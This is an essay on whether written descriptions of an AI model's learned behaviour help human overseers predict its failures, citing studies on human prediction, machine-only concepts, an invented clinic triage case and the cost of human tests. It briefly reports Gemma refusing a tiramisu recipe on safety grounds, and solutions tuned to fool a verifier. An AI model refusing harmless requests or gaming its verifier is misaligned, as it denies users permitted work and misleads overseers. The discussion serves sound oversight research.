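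Human judgements can be cheap when each one is quick. The supplement to the later version of the neuron study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), lists a price of $0.004 for one person's rating of one image and a target budget of about $2.20 per description, enough for 550 ratings. Carrying out a task description usually takes longer than rating an image, so the same number of answers would cost more.

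If a program is optimising descriptions, the sample should come from the ones it currently favours, because a correction measured on the original descriptions may no longer apply. Kirchner and colleagues tested people on solutions from successive rounds for a similar reason. In the variant that rewarded only the verifier's score, only those tests indicated that verifiers that were harder to fool had not made the solutions easier for people to judge.

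## What does a human test add to oversight?

When a language model stands in for human readers, it is worth checking against people only if people's answers matter, and in oversight they often do. Someone has to decide whether to release an AI system, or what it may do unsupervised, before seeing how it handles most inputs. A written description of what the system has learned could help them decide.

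### The argument from foresight

The case for testing such descriptions on people has four steps:

1. An overseer must foresee what a system will do on inputs not yet seen.
2. A description helps with this only if the overseer's predictions from it are right.
3. A model's success with the description does not show that they are right.
4. Researchers must therefore test people's predictions.

A person who reads every output before it takes effect can catch mistakes they didn't foresee. But most systems produce more than people can read, and reading outputs comes too late for someone deciding whether to release the system.

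The second step is also slightly too strong. A description that leads to some wrong predictions can still help an overseer who can run the system. Someone who reads that a model gives worse advice when a question mentions money can try a few such questions, and if the description is wrong, they have wasted only those few trials. An overseer who can't run the system on the cases that matter has to rely on predictions, so the description helps only if it makes those predictions right more often.

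There is good evidence for the third step. Hong and Roth found that explanations improved model judges' predictions far more than people's, though the model judges' results also covered two models that the people did not see. A model's success is still some evidence, because hints that helped models recognise machine-written stories helped people about as much.

The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that researchers need enough human tests to know whether a model's score is a good guide for that kind of description. If the overseer is a model, its predictions are the ones that matter, so the argument gives no reason to test people.

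### The case for relying on the model's response

Researchers who want to know what a model has learned may have good reason to ignore human readers, because the truth of a statement about a model doesn't depend on who can understand it. Most people couldn't diagnose a patient from a medical textbook, but that isn't evidence that the textbook is wrong. On this view, the relevant evidence is how the model responds to the text. Plug-in evaluation, which Hewitt and colleagues used for their trained words, measures that response directly by giving the model the description as a prompt.

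Human results are harder to interpret. Readers may fail because they are tired, forget something or lack skill, and may succeed without understanding anything. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), 8% of participants predicted an algorithm's behaviour with at least 80% accuracy even though their idea of its objective had little or nothing in common with the real one.

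Human tests could also bias research. If researchers keep only the descriptions that people can use, they will discard those about behaviour for which people have no ready concepts, which may be the behaviour overseers most need to know about. For example, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. That property has no ordinary name, and most people would struggle to say which of two answers had more of it, so even a correct description of it would probably fail a human test.

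Although a failed human test does not refute a description, plug-in evaluation doesn't establish that a description is true, because text can cause a behaviour without describing it. "Lack", a machine-only synonym, made answers shorter, and the description with the highest score in that study called for random words, although the model had been trained to give wrong answers. To find out whether a description is true, someone has to compare its ordinary meaning with what the model does.

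The model's response is the right evidence for steering the model, but only part of the evidence for learning the truth about it. A true description that people can't use may be worth rewriting, but it doesn't help a human overseer predict the model's behavior until someone rewrites it.

### New words for machine concepts

It may not always be possible to rewrite a description in ordinary language. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that machines have some concepts people lack. Its example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and people still don't understand the general idea behind it, if there was one.

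A concept that humans and models seem to share may still differ between them. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit represents sentiment as they understand it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call it $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs in ways researchers don't yet understand.

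One objection is that people don't need new words because they can use longer descriptions. The three researchers accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but expect some descriptions to be long and cumbersome. Long descriptions are also hard to combine. Someone who had to explain what a house is every time would find it difficult to talk about houseboats and courthouses. Another objection is that the gap will close as models improve. The researchers expect it to widen, since a machine that surpasses people will use ideas that people have not learned.

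Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge, however, that people can use a new word to refer to a concept without understanding it, and that a learner has to be nearly ready to understand it. They cite the chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves as evidence that experts can learn such concepts. A word for one of these concepts would let the grandmasters discuss it without going back to the positions each time.

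Their own experiments show that new words can control a model. In one, Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers trained a word, $\text{good}_M$, on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for an "extremely $\text{good}_M$" answer, Gemma scored the result 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not $\text{good}_M$". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not $\text{good}_M$, Gemma refused on safety grounds.

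The experiment did not test whether a person who had studied such answers could predict which of two new ones Gemma would score higher, which an overseer would need to do. An ordinary sentence can also express part of what the word revealed, namely that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. Existing words may therefore be enough for simple machine concepts.

If people do need new words, human tests become more important. Readers can guess what an ordinary description means, but a new word means nothing to them until someone teaches it. The only way to tell whether the teaching has worked is to test their predictions on new cases.

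### Ten harmful cases in a hundred

In an invented example, a clinic uses a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. It sorts 90 of 100 test messages correctly and marks the other ten, all urgent, as routine. Another model writes two descriptions of what the sorter has learned. Description A is "Mark a message as urgent if the patient needs care today". Description B is "Mark a message as urgent only if it mentions pain, bleeding or trouble breathing".

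A model executor then follows each description, and researchers score its output against the correct sorting. Two equally able reviewers each read one description and pick out the messages where they expect the sorter to make a harmful mistake. Suppose the reviewer with description A raises no false alarms and the reviewer with description B raises six.

| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
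| Model executor's accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Harmful cases the reviewer foresees | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Reviewer's overall accuracy | 92% | 92% |

A is the better prompt because it states the task correctly. B scores lower with the executor because it is the better description of the sorter, so a model that follows it exactly repeats the sorter's ten mistakes and gets 90%. The clinic should use A to instruct a replacement for the sorter, and B to decide which of the sorter's decisions a nurse should check.

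Choosing by the executor's accuracy would give the reviewer the wrong description. The reviewers' overall accuracy would not help either, because it is the same for both descriptions. Harmless cases dominate this average, so performance on the ten cases that matter has little effect on it. A reviewer who never expected a mistake would be right 90% of the time.

If a missed harmful case costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, the reviewers' errors cost

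$$C_A = 8c_m \qquad\qquad C_B = 2c_m + 6c_f$$

B is cheaper whenever $c_m$ is larger than $c_f$, and overlooking an emergency is clearly worse than reading a message unnecessarily.

Ten harmful cases are too few for a precise result. The 95% interval for 8 out of 10 runs from about 44% to 97%. Over-sampling the model's errors, which Poché and colleagues recommend when testing how well readers can predict a model, would narrow the interval. The false alarms then need to be recalculated at a realistic error rate. If only 1% of real messages led to harmful mistakes, 10,000 messages would include 100 harmful cases. The reviewer with B would flag about 80 of them, along with about 660 harmless messages, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

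### People who learned where a model fails

Few studies have given people a written description of a model's learned behaviour and then scored their predictions. Even recent studies often don't test people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a model to make the predictions and uses that model's score to estimate how useful the explanations are to people.

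*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the reviewer's problem. It reused the multiple-choice questions on which teaching had failed to help in the study by Mozannar and colleagues, along with the same machine-written descriptions of where GPT-3.5 does well or badly. Twenty participants each looked at 20 questions and said whether they would use the model, would not use it or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions and judged the same questions again.

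Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large for a study of this kind (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, while the others gained 11. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some subjects.

| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
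| Global facts | 13 | 87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 60 | 92 |
| Matching none of the descriptions | 0 | 63 |
| Anatomy | 50 | 40 |
| Machine learning | 50 | 8 |
| Moral scenarios | 64 | 12 |

Each figure comes from fewer than 30 judgements on average, so small changes mean little, but the falls for machine learning and moral scenarios are too large to ignore. Stringham and colleagues found that people seemed to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't clearly cover. The average gain hides these falls, just as the average hides the harmful cases at the clinic.

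The study had no group that saw the questions twice without the descriptions, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions again. If "uncertain" counted as a wrong answer, people may also have improved partly because they became more willing to commit to an answer. The descriptions are still the most likely cause, because nearly all the subjects in which people improved were mentioned in them.

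Mozannar and colleagues found no benefit on these questions because they measured how often the person and the model together reached the right answer. Someone can realise that the model will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. This partly answers the objection that human tests are useless for tasks beyond human skill. Researchers can score a prediction using only a record of what the system did, which is how they scored the grandmasters against AlphaZero.

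A reviewer can foresee harm only if they can recognise it. A specialist or another model could help by explaining what a correct output would look like, but if the helper makes the same mistake as the system, the reviewer will miss the harm too. Specialists could check a sample of cases to estimate how often this happens, but only in fields where they can judge the outputs.

### Descriptions too long to hold in mind

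A short list of a model's weaknesses may not warn people about most of its errors. Stringham and colleagues examined 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by the skill they require. They looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong, since a warning about a rarer failure may not be worth learning. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%.

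Lowering the threshold would cover more errors, but it would also lengthen the list and produce more false alarms. The same may happen as models improve, if their remaining errors are scattered across many kinds of problems.

Human testers face obstacles besides length. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* reports that people best predicted algorithms that were "available", "compact" and "aligned". Under those conditions, 61% of participants formed a highly or completely accurate idea of the algorithm's objective, compared with less than 1% under other conditions. Once they had the right idea, they rarely had trouble applying it. Written descriptions could therefore help by saving people the work of finding the idea, though this is less promising for behaviour that no compact description can capture.

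A search tool, or a model that picks out the relevant passage for each case, could reduce how much the reader has to remember. It might also prevent mismatches like those on moral scenarios. But the reader would then depend on which passages the tool selects, and a single passage may mislead if the behaviour depends on several parts of the description. A test should therefore give readers the same tool they will have at work. Researchers could also test separate passages on small groups of people, but this would not show whether one person could use the whole description.

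### Confidence without accuracy

A convincing description can be worse for a reviewer than none, because a reviewer who feels sure may stop checking. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised people's average confidence in their predictions of GPT-4's answers from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy by only two percentage points. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. At other times, people relied on a plausible detail that did not determine the answer. One participant expected GPT-4 to call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

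Confidence can also mislead people about the answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people, in which explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

People's judgements of the text are no safeguard, according to *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 29 people predicted the next action of a software agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, before and after reading an explanation. The agents were not language models, but a language model wrote most of the explanations. In the researchers' own method, it worked from a decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with these explanations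 than with none, and about 14 times higher than with explanations based on raw records of the agent's actions. The explanations based on raw records may well have been worse than none.

Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation. Some said in interviews that they knew an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but still liked it, because it could have been right for a different agent. Participants also could not reliably detect invented facts. Each explanation concerned a single moment, so these results may not apply to a general description of behaviour.

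A weak test could hide such problems. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people read a summary of an agent's behaviour and chose which of three short videos showed that agent. The agents included one that pursued its goal and one that acted at random. A summary can be good enough to tell those two apart but not to predict what either will do next.

Some forms of help may reduce false confidence. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. An assistant could look up sources and point out contradictions, but this would not expose a description that is consistent and wrong. To catch such a description, reviewers need to predict what the system will do on a sample of cases and then check. The results would show them how far to trust their own judgement on similar cases, though not on unfamiliar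 ones.

### The cost of human tests

The study by Stringham and colleagues cost $390, or about 49 cents for each of its 800 judgements. Qualified reviewers for medical or legal systems would cost far more. The study's main difficulty was finding reliable participants. In a pilot with six crowd workers, some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task. Even after the researchers rewrote the instructions, they trusted the responses of only two of six participants. They eventually recruited doctoral students and their friends, with whom they could discuss the task.

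Testing a random sample reduces the cost but doesn't work well for rare harms. If a system causes harm in one case out of 1,000, the chance that a sample of 500 cases contains no harmful one is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

At 49 cents per judgement, the test would cost about $244 and would probably reveal nothing about whether the reviewer can foresee harm. Researchers can avoid this by adding cases where they already know the system causes harm. A model could search for more such cases, and people could check the ones it finds. Neither method can test whether a reviewer would foresee a kind of harm that no person or model has yet discovered.
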